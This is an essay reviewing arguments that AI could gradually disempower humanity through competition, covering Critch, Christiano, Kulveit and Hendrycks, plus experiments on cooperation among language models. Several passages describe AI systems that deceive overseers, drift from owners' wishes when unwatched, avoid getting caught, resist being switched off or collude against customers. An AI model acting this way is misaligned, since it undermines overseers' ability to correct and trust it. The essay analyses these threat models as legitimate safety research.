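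The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to institutions. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he asked who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. His answer was "Moloch", his name for competitive pressures that trap everyone and that no one controls. In *Ascended Economy* (2016), he imagined a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops serving human values. The production web, described five years later, is nearly the same scenario.

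Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists the ascended economy among earlier work on dangers that have no single agent behind them. Critch also reports that his descriptions of the production web reminded more than one colleague of "Moloch". He adds to this earlier work the claim that different agents could carry out the steps without changing the result.

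Kulveit and colleagues also cite Alexander for describing how the world might reach what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a "Disneyland with no children". This is a civilisation that keeps growing after losing all consciousness, so nobody is left to enjoy it. *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on AI takeover, therefore also contains a version of the evolutionary argument.

### Competition between states

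Political scientists reached similar conclusions by studying war and power. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) examines how far technology determines history. Dafoe argues that people can ignore competition for a while, but that military and economic rivalry limits which choices last. For example, a ruler could ban guns, but might soon lose power if neighbouring states kept theirs.

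This is the competition premise of the slow accounts, and it doesn't require a machine with goals. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe for it, and a 2024 paper by MacInnes and others on how competition shapes the internal structure of states. MacInnes and his co-authors argue that a technology that seems beneficial can still make people worse off if it helps unequal societies compete against more equal ones.

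Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe later introduced the idea of structural risk, danger that comes from the relationship between actors. Critch applies it to his "flash war", in which better detectors would make false alarms rarer but the countries would still distrust each other and threaten each other with annihilation. He thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid too little attention to the feedback that keeps such situations going, and the concept of a RAAP is partly meant to address that feedback.

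### The sources that Critch and Kulveit name

Critch's list of forerunners includes several from outside alignment research, such as the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in tightly connected systems, and a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for companies to compete at regulating AI. Critch complains that researchers in the humanities and social sciences have done most of the work on such processes, while technical researchers have neglected them.

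Other items on the list were written by people who worry about takeover. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the 2016 paper he cites on AI companies that cut corners on safety to win a race. *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), about how societies get stuck with bad arrangements, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop the takeover argument.

Kulveit and colleagues state more directly what they were building on. They present their argument as a generalisation of earlier studies of how AI might affect the economy and culture separately, and cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz and a 2023 paper on "machine culture". Neither belongs to the literature on takeover. But they also borrowed from that literature, citing Bostrom's 2014 book when they describe governments that come to see people as threats.

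Citations are imperfect evidence of where an idea came from, because authors often discover similar work after they have had the idea. For instance, Critch says he had only recently learned of the sociological concept of a "field", which explains people's behaviour by the structure around them. It resembles his own concept, but he can hardly have started from it.

### Christiano's earlier optimism

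In *What failure looks like*, Christiano says that none of his concerns are novel, but he names no earlier source for Part I apart from thanking Wei Dai for an example. Six years earlier, he had considered and rejected the evolutionary argument.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, responds to the worry that competition will eliminate altruism by arguing that natural selection does not favour selfishness among agents that plan ahead. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has just as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Selection favours patience, because people who care about the distant future will do more to shape it. Christiano expected these patient people's long-term values to be fairly altruistic.

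This optimism depends on people being able to pass on their values. Christiano pointed out that children share their parents' values only roughly, and that a foundation's new staff gradually change its values. He thought machine intelligence might let people choose their successors' values directly. If AI systems have values that nobody chose, much of the reason for optimism disappears. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later paper examining his argument, adds that people with good values might have great influence and still fail to make the future go well.

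In a review of the 2019 post, Zack M. Davis called Part I a "dark mirror" of the 2013 essay. In both, he wrote, the whole economy takes off, and the question is how humane it will still be when its values become fixed. This reading fits the two texts well, although Christiano doesn't make the connection in the post. It also suggests that Christiano's pessimism did not come from the evolutionary argument. He had already answered that argument, and the 2019 post is about what happens if alignment fails.

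Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which appeared two months before Christiano's post, supports this view of the post's origins. Ngo lists six arguments, including an earlier one of Christiano's. In that argument, AI systems soon earn most of the money and run the most important companies. Firms and countries that slow down to align their systems lose to those that don't, and eventually people can no longer correct systems whose values differ from theirs. Ngo says that most of the six arguments, particularly Christiano's, build on Yudkowsky and Bostrom's original one.

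Ngo also says that a person could accept any one of the six arguments without accepting the others. So he thinks an argument can grow out of an earlier one without depending on all of its premises. Christiano's argument is only partly independent, though. It doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence, but it still requires AI with the wrong values.

### Shared people and forums

The two lines also share many people and institutions. Bostrom contributed to both. Critch had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dafoe ran a centre for AI governance at Bostrom's institute. Carlsmith, who set out the takeover argument premise by premise, later gave a talk on whether good values could survive competition after people had solved alignment. He worried that they might lose to "locust-like" values that favour growth for its own sake.

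Much of the debate took place on the same few websites. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* discusses the traditional argument about goal-directed AI, Drexler's AI services and Christiano's two scenarios in one chapter on AI risk. It also mentions, as a further argument, the worry that AI will outcompete people economically. Shah thanks Critch, among others, for help with the review. The 2022 announcement of the research group Kulveit belongs to linked to Christiano's 2019 post.

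Kulveit and colleagues also thank Shulman, who had challenged Christiano about robot armies, for conversations and feedback. They therefore consulted someone who knew the takeover argument very well, but this does not show that they adopted his premises.

All this makes it nearly certain that the researchers who developed the slow accounts knew the takeover argument, and likely that it helped draw their attention to catastrophic risks from AI. It is much weaker evidence that their own arguments depend on the takeover argument's premises. Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, covers both superintelligence and asteroids, and the risk from asteroids doesn't depend on misaligned AI.

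The overlap does affect how much weight to give these authors' agreement. Ngo worries that people who already expect an AI catastrophe may be too easily convinced by new arguments for one, and he calls it a warning sign when a field keeps its conclusions but changes its reasons. He also gives a counterexample, which he credits to Beth Barnes. In the 1930s, people could have feared that nuclear weapons might be used deliberately, go off by accident, destabilise politics, or set off a far larger chain reaction than expected. The last fear was mistaken, but the weapons were still dangerous.

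The dates also make it less likely that the evolutionary argument was a fallback. Bostrom published it in 2002, alongside the scenario of a badly programmed superintelligence and before most of the detailed criticism of the takeover argument. It is more reasonable to suspect a fallback in the accounts that appeared from 2019 onwards, after critics such as Drexler had attacked the older argument. Even if those accounts were devised as fallbacks, they could still be sound, and we can't tell from their history whether they would hold if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

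## Whether AI that does what its owners want would prevent the outcome

Critics of the slow accounts raised this question under Critch's post in 2021 and again after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025. Both times they granted that companies and states would automate nearly everything and compete hard, but asked why that would end in catastrophe if every AI system were intent-aligned with its operator. If it would not, the slow accounts depend on the takeover argument's premise of misalignment, even though they also have other premises.

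### Where a loyal company would turn against its shareholders

Vanessa Kosoy opened the 2021 debate in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. She thought the companies' software in the post's stories was not aligned with its users, which is the ordinary problem alignment researchers already study. She could imagine a different problem, in which AI systems aligned with different people get stuck in an arrangement that is bad for all of them, but she didn't find it in the stories. Critch replied that he had meant this second problem.

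Christiano went through the production web step by step, asking what a loyal system would do. A company aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, so competition explains why the companies produce so much but not what happens to the proceeds. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders, and how the goal of benefiting them could disappear if every machine had it. A loyal chief executive would be open with a worried board, and if food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

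Critch answered that the boards would give up control themselves. At first, the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its decisions. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it more and more often to act without consulting them. The AI might warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

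Christiano did not accept that this system was aligned. He wrote that a machine which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He said the same of a machine that does good things only when someone can check.

Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how hard the checks would be. If a small team can fix the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If fixing it takes much of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. This supports Critch a little, because checks that take little human labour could still be too slow for a company whose rivals close deals in seconds. But his scenario still involves a system that drifts when nobody is watching, which full intent alignment would rule out.

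Later in the exchange, Critch described a version in which the AI is loyal to its owners. Two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group that cares more about efficiency and power forms too gradually for anyone to organise against it. The group's automated companies make that culture more productive, and the other culture tolerates a similar group in order to keep up. The AI does what these groups want, but they too eventually lose control of their own existence, through carelessness or by choice.

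In this version, the danger comes from people who don't much mind whether humanity survives rather than from misaligned machines, so it doesn't depend on the misalignment premise. But those people would have to win, and Christiano asked why they would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing and also invested their money to gain influence. Critch suggested that the parts of each culture devoted to production would cooperate with each other better than the cultures as a whole would. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese manufacturers would do worse than one that charged for them, so he saw no reason for competition to favour sharing. Critch didn't give an example that settled this, and said he would try to clear up the confusion in a new post.

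### Alignment as a matter of degree

Part of the disagreement was about the word "aligned". Christiano meant intent alignment, whereas Critch preferred to ask how aligned a system is. Critch warned against treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, because repeated multiplication leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.9999 to almost zero (about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup> after a million multiplications).

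If each of a million independent decisions has a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable to the people it affects, the chance that all of them are acceptable is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An economy run by AI would make far more than a million decisions, so on this view even excellent alignment would not be enough.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody ever corrects them, and both assumptions may well be false. If a million copies of the same model make the same mistakes, the probability that they are all right together might be close to 99.99 per cent, though they might also all be wrong together, as in Christiano's correlated failure. As for correction, suppose that each decision moves a company 0.01 per cent of the way from what its owners want to something they don't want, and that a correction after each decision removes 1 per cent of the accumulated gap. The company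 will then stay about 99 per cent aligned, whether it makes a million decisions or a billion.

Critch anticipated the idea that nearly aligned systems might correct themselves until they were almost perfectly aligned. He called this a "basin of convergence" and doubted that it was wide. His story of the boards also suggests why corrections might stop, since the directors give up the meetings at which they correct the AI. But a loyal AI would look for its own mistakes between meetings and ask for another meeting if it found a serious mistake. So the calculation is a good warning about nearly aligned systems that nobody supervises, but it doesn't show that small errors must add up to a catastrophe.

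### Two companies with loyal AI

Competition can hurt the owners of AI systems even when the systems are perfectly loyal. Suppose two companies each rely on such a system and must decide whether to keep human checks on it. The checks are worth having because a loyal AI can misunderstand its owners, and because the owners may want to keep deciding what the company is for. But the checks slow the company down. The invented numbers below show how well each company's owners do, with Company A's first.

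| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its checks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's owners do better by dropping their checks whatever B does. They get 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its checks, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops them. A's AI therefore recommends dropping the checks, and B's AI gives its owners the same advice. Both sets of owners end up with 2, when they could have had 3 if both had kept their checks. More loyal AI wouldn't help, because each system is already giving its owners the best advice available.

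A binding agreement would help. Suppose both companies sign a contract under which anyone who drops the checks pays a fine of 2. Dropping them now brings a company 2 if the other keeps its checks and 0 if it doesn't, while keeping them still brings 3 or 1. Both systems now recommend keeping the checks, and both sets of owners get 3. Loyal systems would also recommend signing the contract, as long as somebody could detect a breach and collect the fine.

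Companies that face the same choice repeatedly might cooperate without a contract. Each could keep its checks until the other drops them, and then drop its own for good. This can deter cheating only if the cheated company survives the first time. If it does, a company that cheats gains one point once and loses one point in every later round, so cheating brings no expected gain if the chance of another round is always at least a half.

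In this example, loyal AI leaves its owners worse off than they need to be, but a score of 2 doesn't represent extinction. If everyone died when both companies dropped their checks, the score for that outcome might be minus 100. A company whose rival had already dropped its checks would then do much better to keep its own. Companies would again have reason to drop their checks if the danger came from thousands of them and each added very little to it, because each could reason that its own choice would hardly affect whether people survive. The same would be true if the owners didn't know about the danger.

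Carl Shulman thought that loyal AI would mostly remove both of these conditions. He expected honest AI advisers to tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition was going to kill them. Those leaders have legal authority over the companies and the force to back it up. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, so only a few governments would have to agree. He thought they would treat the problem more like avoiding nuclear war than like cutting carbon emissions. He concluded that good alignment between each system and its operator "basically blocks" Critch's scenarios, except in a world where AI let small companies and countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

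Critch did not share this confidence in governments. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom between cultures, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system.

Kosoy thought loyal AI could help people design the agreements too. She took Critch to be arguing that AI systems must be built to cooperate, or competition will push each of them to give up alignment for performance. She replied that people who already had loyal AI could ask it to design more cooperative AI. An uncooperative system might also choose to become cooperative if it thought others might do the same. She thought the question needed much more research, but found it plausible that solving alignment for each system would also solve cooperation.

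One commenter defended the flash war, Critch's story of two countries with automated defences, by supposing that the AI was loyal but incompetent. In this version, national leaders wrongly believe that their systems are good at military bargaining. The systems honestly recommend threats of instant retaliation, and a war starts that nobody wanted. The sceptical side answered that leaders would be unlikely to hand over such decisions irreversibly to an AI that couldn't forecast the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well at many other things and assume that it was good at this too. This seems to be a real gap in the argument that loyal AI would prevent the outcome. But it depends on the AI being incompetent at this task, which would be true only for a limited period, and it leads to a sudden war rather than a slow loss of control.

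The 2021 debate therefore went largely against Critch's original stories. One reader compared them with Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and thought that both accounts required failures of coordination and alignment, and that fixing either failure would make them implausible.

### Loyal to a person or to an organisation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised much the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if people had solved single-single alignment, the problem the paper describes would not be existential. People would ask their AI systems what was likely to happen under different forms of government, and would avoid any predicted to leave humanity powerless. They wouldn't need to be wise or public-spirited to do this, because shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their own power and would vote against changes that threatened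 it. Greenblatt could imagine organisations deluding many people, but he couldn't imagine very powerful people failing to ask for advice before their own organisations had deluded them too.

He thought small groups might use loyal AI to seize power, wars or engineered diseases might kill huge numbers of people, and nearly everyone might soon be out of work. But in each case some people would still be in charge.

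One of the paper's authors replied that companies, government departments and other organisations will mostly be the ones deploying AI, rather than individuals, and that these organisations already serve people less well than they seem to. Even a chief executive or a prime minister spends much of the time doing what the organisation requires, in return for money and status. The author gave the example of an AI that politely tells its user that humanity is on a path to disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The AI then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems are watching, and offers mental health advice instead.

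The author's point is that such an AI is not fully loyal to its user. Loyalty to an organisation can be very different from loyalty to a person. If a company's AI obeys the people who own the company, Greenblatt's argument works well. If it serves the company's growth even when every owner would object, the owners can lose control even though the AI does exactly what it was set up to do. Greenblatt agreed that aligning every AI with something like a charity's mission statement would be dangerous, but he didn't think people in power would be foolish enough to put such a system in charge of them.

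Another participant defended the paper with a thought experiment. Two teams of people and AI compete, and the one with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Team A wins, and its people are no longer in control.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and why B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. A loyal AI could seek power in the same way as A's and still let its people decide what to do with the results. He then considered a case in which alignment is unsolved and B stops for a month to work on it. He assumed that either team could start up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. B still finishes first if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-third chance of happening. If its alignment work has an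 even chance of success, its chance of winning with its people in charge is one-sixth, compared with about a half if alignment were already solved. So B does do badly in this contest, but mainly because it has to work on alignment and its rival doesn't. He thought this was a one-time setback for B, whereas he took the other participant to be assuming a permanent one.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another of the paper's authors, conceded more to Greenblatt. He called the objection obvious, said the paper had not directly addressed it, and agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient. He described gradual disempowerment as "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". He still worried that people might fail at collective action even if everybody had a perfectly loyal representative. But he wasn't certain, and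 thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together".

Duvenaud imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a way to end the arms race, or they might rush to make threats they couldn't take back, or refuse a power-sharing deal because it might weaken their states later. He also compared humanity to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some monkeys have human advocates who sincerely try to help. But the advocates have less time to earn money than people who work only for themselves, so they gradually lose influence. Companies and governments keep bidding for the land, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell.

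The arms race is a good example of how loyal AI might fail, because every AI diplomat in it has an owner who could lose. The monkey analogy is a weaker example because, as Duvenaud says, some of the humans in the city are not loyal to any monkey.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, explained why a personal AI might still be too weak to protect its owner. If ordinary people get loyal AI, companies and states will get it too, and they can afford to run much stronger systems. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are still human, and the person can sometimes outsmart them. In future, a person's cheap AI might face the most capable model available. The company's systems could also share information and work together easily, while its customers' systems would all have different goals. Kulveit still thought personal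 representatives would help, but that people would also need something like a state whose purpose was to empower its citizens.

This strengthens the case that most people could lose influence even if all AI were loyal, but the company that wins the lawsuit still has owners. For everyone to lose power, including the owners, either they must lose control of their organisations or they must fail to agree on how to respond to something that threatens them all.

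### Experiments on cooperation among AI agents

Researchers have begun to test a small version of Duvenaud's question by having language models play social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but all of them end up worse off if everyone is selfish. Some early results suggested that more capable models cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in games where players can contribute to a shared fund. The reasoning models were more likely to keep their money and benefit from the other players' contributions.

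Some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private thoughts that models wrote down during 45 runs of a shared task. OpenAI's o3 used terms like "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although the task had no market. Written reasoning may be a rationalisation rather than the real cause of a decision, but the pattern was consistent. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, hardly ever withheld anything on purpose but still got poor results because it wasn't good enough at the task.

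A much larger comparison found no general tendency for more capable models to cooperate less. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the example of the two companies, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a single round.

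Affonso found that cooperation depended more on which company had built a model than on its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent over several generations of OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3 per cent to 56.8 per cent among Google's. Anthropic's more capable models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its cheaper ones about 40 per cent. Yet all 25 models had fairly similar scores for coordination and strategic thinking, which suggests that training affects cooperation largely independently of how capable a model is.

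A model that cooperates often may not be serving its owner well, because loyalty to one owner can conflict with cooperation with everyone else. In the last round of a ten-round game, nobody can punish a player for cheating, so an owner who wanted as many points as possible would prefer a model that cheated then. In Affonso's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, despite cooperating in most of the earlier rounds. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that Claude 4.6 kept cooperating to the end with generous partners, and that GPT-5.2 reliably did not. An opponent who knew which model it faced could choose the best moment to cheat.

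Better memory doesn't reliably help players cooperate either, although they need to remember who cheated to punish cheating. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it was shown one earlier round and only 25 per cent when it was shown 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds it was shown.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful experiment for the question of loyal AI because it changed the rules of the games as well as the models. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same scores as the two companies' choice, with one point subtracted from each. When six recent models played this and three other dilemmas for a single round, all were consistently selfish, regardless of size or whether they used reasoning. Affonso's models probably cooperated more because they played repeated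 rounds.

Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of making cooperation pay:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- Reputation: players change partners but can see how each new partner has behaved.
- Mediation: players can let a trusted third party choose for them, under rules that everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

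Under any of these arrangements, rational and entirely selfish players provably can reach an outcome that is better for all of them than the one they would reach without it, though they won't necessarily do so. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best with capable models, while cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. The models usually gave self-interest as at least part of their reason for cooperating.

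Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition by letting the models that scored best become more common, and found that this increased cooperation when these arrangements were in place. The result counts against the idea that competition always favours whoever ignores the common good. If agreements are binding, a system that can make and keep them may do better than one that can't.

But the researchers guaranteed the hardest part, which was that the contracts would take effect and the mediator could be trusted. Rival companies and states would have to build institutions that could do the same, and agree on them while each still feared falling behind. The experiments also can't show how much better future AI systems would be at designing such institutions, which is the improvement Kosoy was counting on. The results make it more plausible that loyal AI could escape the trap once somebody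 can enforce a deal, but they don't show whether anybody could.

Even an enforceable deal protects only the people whose interests it covers. Affonso cites earlier studies in which simple pricing programs learned to collude at customers' expense. Loyal systems could reach agreements that serve the owners of every large company very well and still leave out people who own nothing and whose work nobody needs.

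## Whether competition selects against spending on people

If every AI system obeys its owner, misalignment can't explain why the economy would stop providing for people. The usual explanation in the slow accounts is competition, because a company or state that spends money on people has less left to grow with than a rival that doesn't. How far the rival gets ahead depends mainly on how much the other spends on people and how long they compete.

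### Selection among AI systems

A detailed version of the argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified. Natural selection acts on any population that meets all of them:

1. Variation: its members differ from each other.
2. Retention: new members tend to resemble earlier ones.
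3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these three conditions requires genes. Web browsers meet all three, for example. Google's Chrome spread because it had features people wanted, and Microsoft eventually gave up on Internet Explorer and built a new browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too, because companies adapt the systems to different jobs, build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and copy whatever works best.

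Hendrycks then asks which traits would spread. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more. Hendrycks expects similar pressures to favour systems that deceive people, gain power and make themselves hard to switch off. He calls such systems "selfish", by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

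Much of this leads back to the takeover argument. Hendrycks argues that competition produces AI systems that seek power and care little about people. Intent alignment would prevent that if every system had it, but he doubts that every system would, because careless developers could build less altruistic AI that outcompetes the rest. However, the AI that tries not to get caught is doing what its owner wants, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on misalignment.

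In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen criticised Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion without a formal model. He argued that, at least for a while, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so selection should favour those systems. Most employers don't look for ruthless assistants. People could also use contracts to give AI systems a reason to work for them.

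Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. An AI that only appears useful will sell too, and one that learns from human approval may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily customers can judge the work. Customers can quickly tell whether a picture is good, but a pension fund's members may not discover for decades that its AI took foolish risks.

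Selection can also favour a trait without the trait becoming more common. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population. The equation adds two effects: how strongly the trait is associated with spreading, and how much new members differ from the ones they came from. AI developers can make the second effect very large by retraining a successful system to remove a fault before releasing the next version. So AI systems could become more honest on average even while selection favoured deception, provided developers found and removed it faster than it spread.

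### What spending on people costs an owner

Selection could also act on people who own perfectly obedient AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every owner earns a return of 30 per cent a year. One owner reinvests all of it, while others spend part of it on people. If another owner reinvests a share *s* of the return, the ratio of the first owner's wealth to theirs grows each year by a factor of 1.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3*s*). The table shows the cumulative effect.

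| Share of the return reinvested | Factor by which full reinvestment is ahead after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 95% | 1.79 | 3.19 |
| 80% | 10.6 | 113 |

An owner who reinvests 99 per cent of the return and spends the other 1 per cent on people hardly falls behind in a century. After fifty years, that 1 per cent would be worth more than a thousand times the owner's original fortune.

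Spending 20 per cent of the return is much more costly. If the two owners began with equal wealth, the one who spent this much would have about 9 per cent of their combined wealth after fifty years and less than 1 per cent after a century. But this owner would still be about 47,000 times richer after fifty years than at the start. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is relative disempowerment, far from absolute disempowerment.

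The gap also depends on how fast the economy grows. With a return of 5 per cent instead of 30, an owner who spent a fifth of that return each year would fall behind by a factor of only 1.6 in fifty years. Such competition has existed for centuries without eliminating generous owners, possibly in part because growth was slow. With explosive growth, equally generous owners would fall much further behind.

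These figures assume that owners spend a fixed share of their return on people. Keeping a given number of people comfortable might instead cost a fixed amount. Suppose an owner starts with 100, earns 30% a year and spends 6 a year on people. A rival who starts with the same amount and spends nothing pulls ahead at first, but never becomes more than 1.25 times as rich, because 6 soon becomes a trivial part of the owner's return.

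Carl Shulman made a similar argument on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), about two imagined civilisations competing to spread through space. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

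While expanding, the Eudaimonians would only have to carry their values with them. Each probe would need a huge store of information to navigate and build copies of itself, and instructions about what to do at the end would add perhaps one part in a billion to that store. Shulman suggested that this might slow the probes by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind. Digital copies can check each other for errors, so the instructions would be much less likely to mutate than genes are. And because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the tiny disadvantage could not grow indefinitely.

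Robin Hanson replied in the comments that the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought programming self-control into a probe was easier than finding a patient human. Another commenter doubted the Eudaimonians could defend their settlements without spending everything on weapons.

Shulman's argument works well for values, which can be acted on later, but less well for people who are already alive and need to eat every year. An economy on Earth also has no obvious point after which everyone can safely stop competing. His argument does show that competition need not remove a goal just because the goal is unrelated to growth. The important question for the slow accounts is how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people alive and in charge.

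### Rising prices and secure property

That cost may rise. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, describe how machines could raise the price of things people need. Companies can build more machines but can't make more land. If machines do the work and land is scarce, wages fall and landowners collect the gains.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a future in which AI systems act for their own ends and buy what they need to multiply. AI rapidly gets more efficient at turning energy and silicon into more AI, while people turn food and housing into more people about as efficiently as they always have. People benefit at first, because machines make many goods cheap and mostly need materials that people don't. Later, the machines compete with people for land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if more and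 more people decided they couldn't afford to raise children the way they hoped to.

This can change the result for the owner who spends 6 a year. Suppose the owner spends that money on renting land, and the rent rises by 30 per cent a year, as fast as the rival's wealth. The spending never becomes trivial, and the owner runs out of money in the twenty-second year. But an owner who already had enough land wouldn't have to pay the higher rent.

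Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that people might have to keep a share of the land and be forbidden to sell it. Otherwise they might sell too early, because AI systems may be more patient and could earn more from the land. People would also need permanent rights to a supply of energy, or an income that rose with prices. A tax on land could help pay for this income without discouraging production, since the amount of land stays the same whatever the tax.

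Two assumptions limit what this adds to the slow accounts. First, in the version with independent AI, people have failed to keep ownership of the machines, so the machines no longer serve owners. If people still owned them, the same rise in prices would leave some people very rich and others unable to pay their rent. Second, Korinek and Stiglitz assume that the machines respect property rights, though they note that superintelligent AI might not.

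Secure property matters as much in the growth example as it did for Bostrom's hobbyists. Without it, a rival ten times richer might take what the more generous owners have. The danger would then come from force or political influence, and competition would explain only how the rival became rich enough to use them.

Even perfectly secure property rights and a 30 per cent return on savings would not help people who own nothing. Someone who lives on wages depends on an employer who needs workers, an owner who chooses to be generous or a government that taxes the owners. The selection argument therefore applies much more strongly to most people than to the owners of AI companies.

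A tax that every company pays needn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that legal incentives could work even on companies that people own but AI systems run. Such a company would lose money if its AI managers wasted or stole its resources, so competition would favour companies that pursued coherent goals and avoided fines. If they are right, the law can partly determine which companies competition favours. This helps with Hendrycks's example of the AI that tries not to get caught, if the authorities catch it often enough, but it doesn't stop companies from moving to a country with lower taxes.

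### When helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) supply the kind of formal model that Cowen asked for. They group AI systems into families that share software and hardware, so one failure can hit a whole family. Between failures, each copy can either use all its earnings to make more copies or give up some of those earnings to help people. After a failure, people repair some of the copies and try to choose the helpful ones.

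Selection can then favour helping people, even though it slows growth in ordinary times. Suppose a failure happens in 2 per cent of AI generations, each of which is one cycle of training and use, and helping costs a copy 10 per cent of its earnings. If the AI can't repair itself, and people always repair the copies that helped them and no others, the most successful family in the long run is one in which 20 per cent of actions help people, which is the chance of a failure divided by the cost of helping. A family that never helped would grow faster until the first failure and then die out.

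Selection favours helping people only if the help brings the family a benefit that its rivals don't get. If AI makes people richer and they then repair every system equally, unhelpful families benefit just as much without giving anything up. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favours no help. This qualifies the idea that institutions serve people because they need people. An AI company might depend heavily on a healthy, educated population and still do best by letting other companies pay for the health and education.

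With the same numbers, the AI stops helping altogether once its own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people can provide. It also stops if people choose the right copies less than about 86 per cent of the time, even if it can't repair itself. But if people reward helpful systems between failures with enough extra money or computing power to make up for the resources used in helping, after allowing for people's mistakes, selection favours systems that always help. So Cowen's point about customers holds in this model as long as customers can tell which systems are good for them and have something to offer in return.

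Both conditions could fail over time. AI families might need fewer resources to repair themselves than to rely on people for repair. They might also become so numerous that people's limited capacity for repair makes little difference to each copy. And people might leave the work of checking AI to others, because everyone benefits from it but only those who do it bear the burden.

Lo and Zhao model this last problem as natural selection among humans, in which people who check AI have fewer descendants than people who don't. Such selection would be far too slow to matter if AI changes the economy within decades. Free riding could happen much faster, but governments could also respond quickly by paying inspectors out of taxes.

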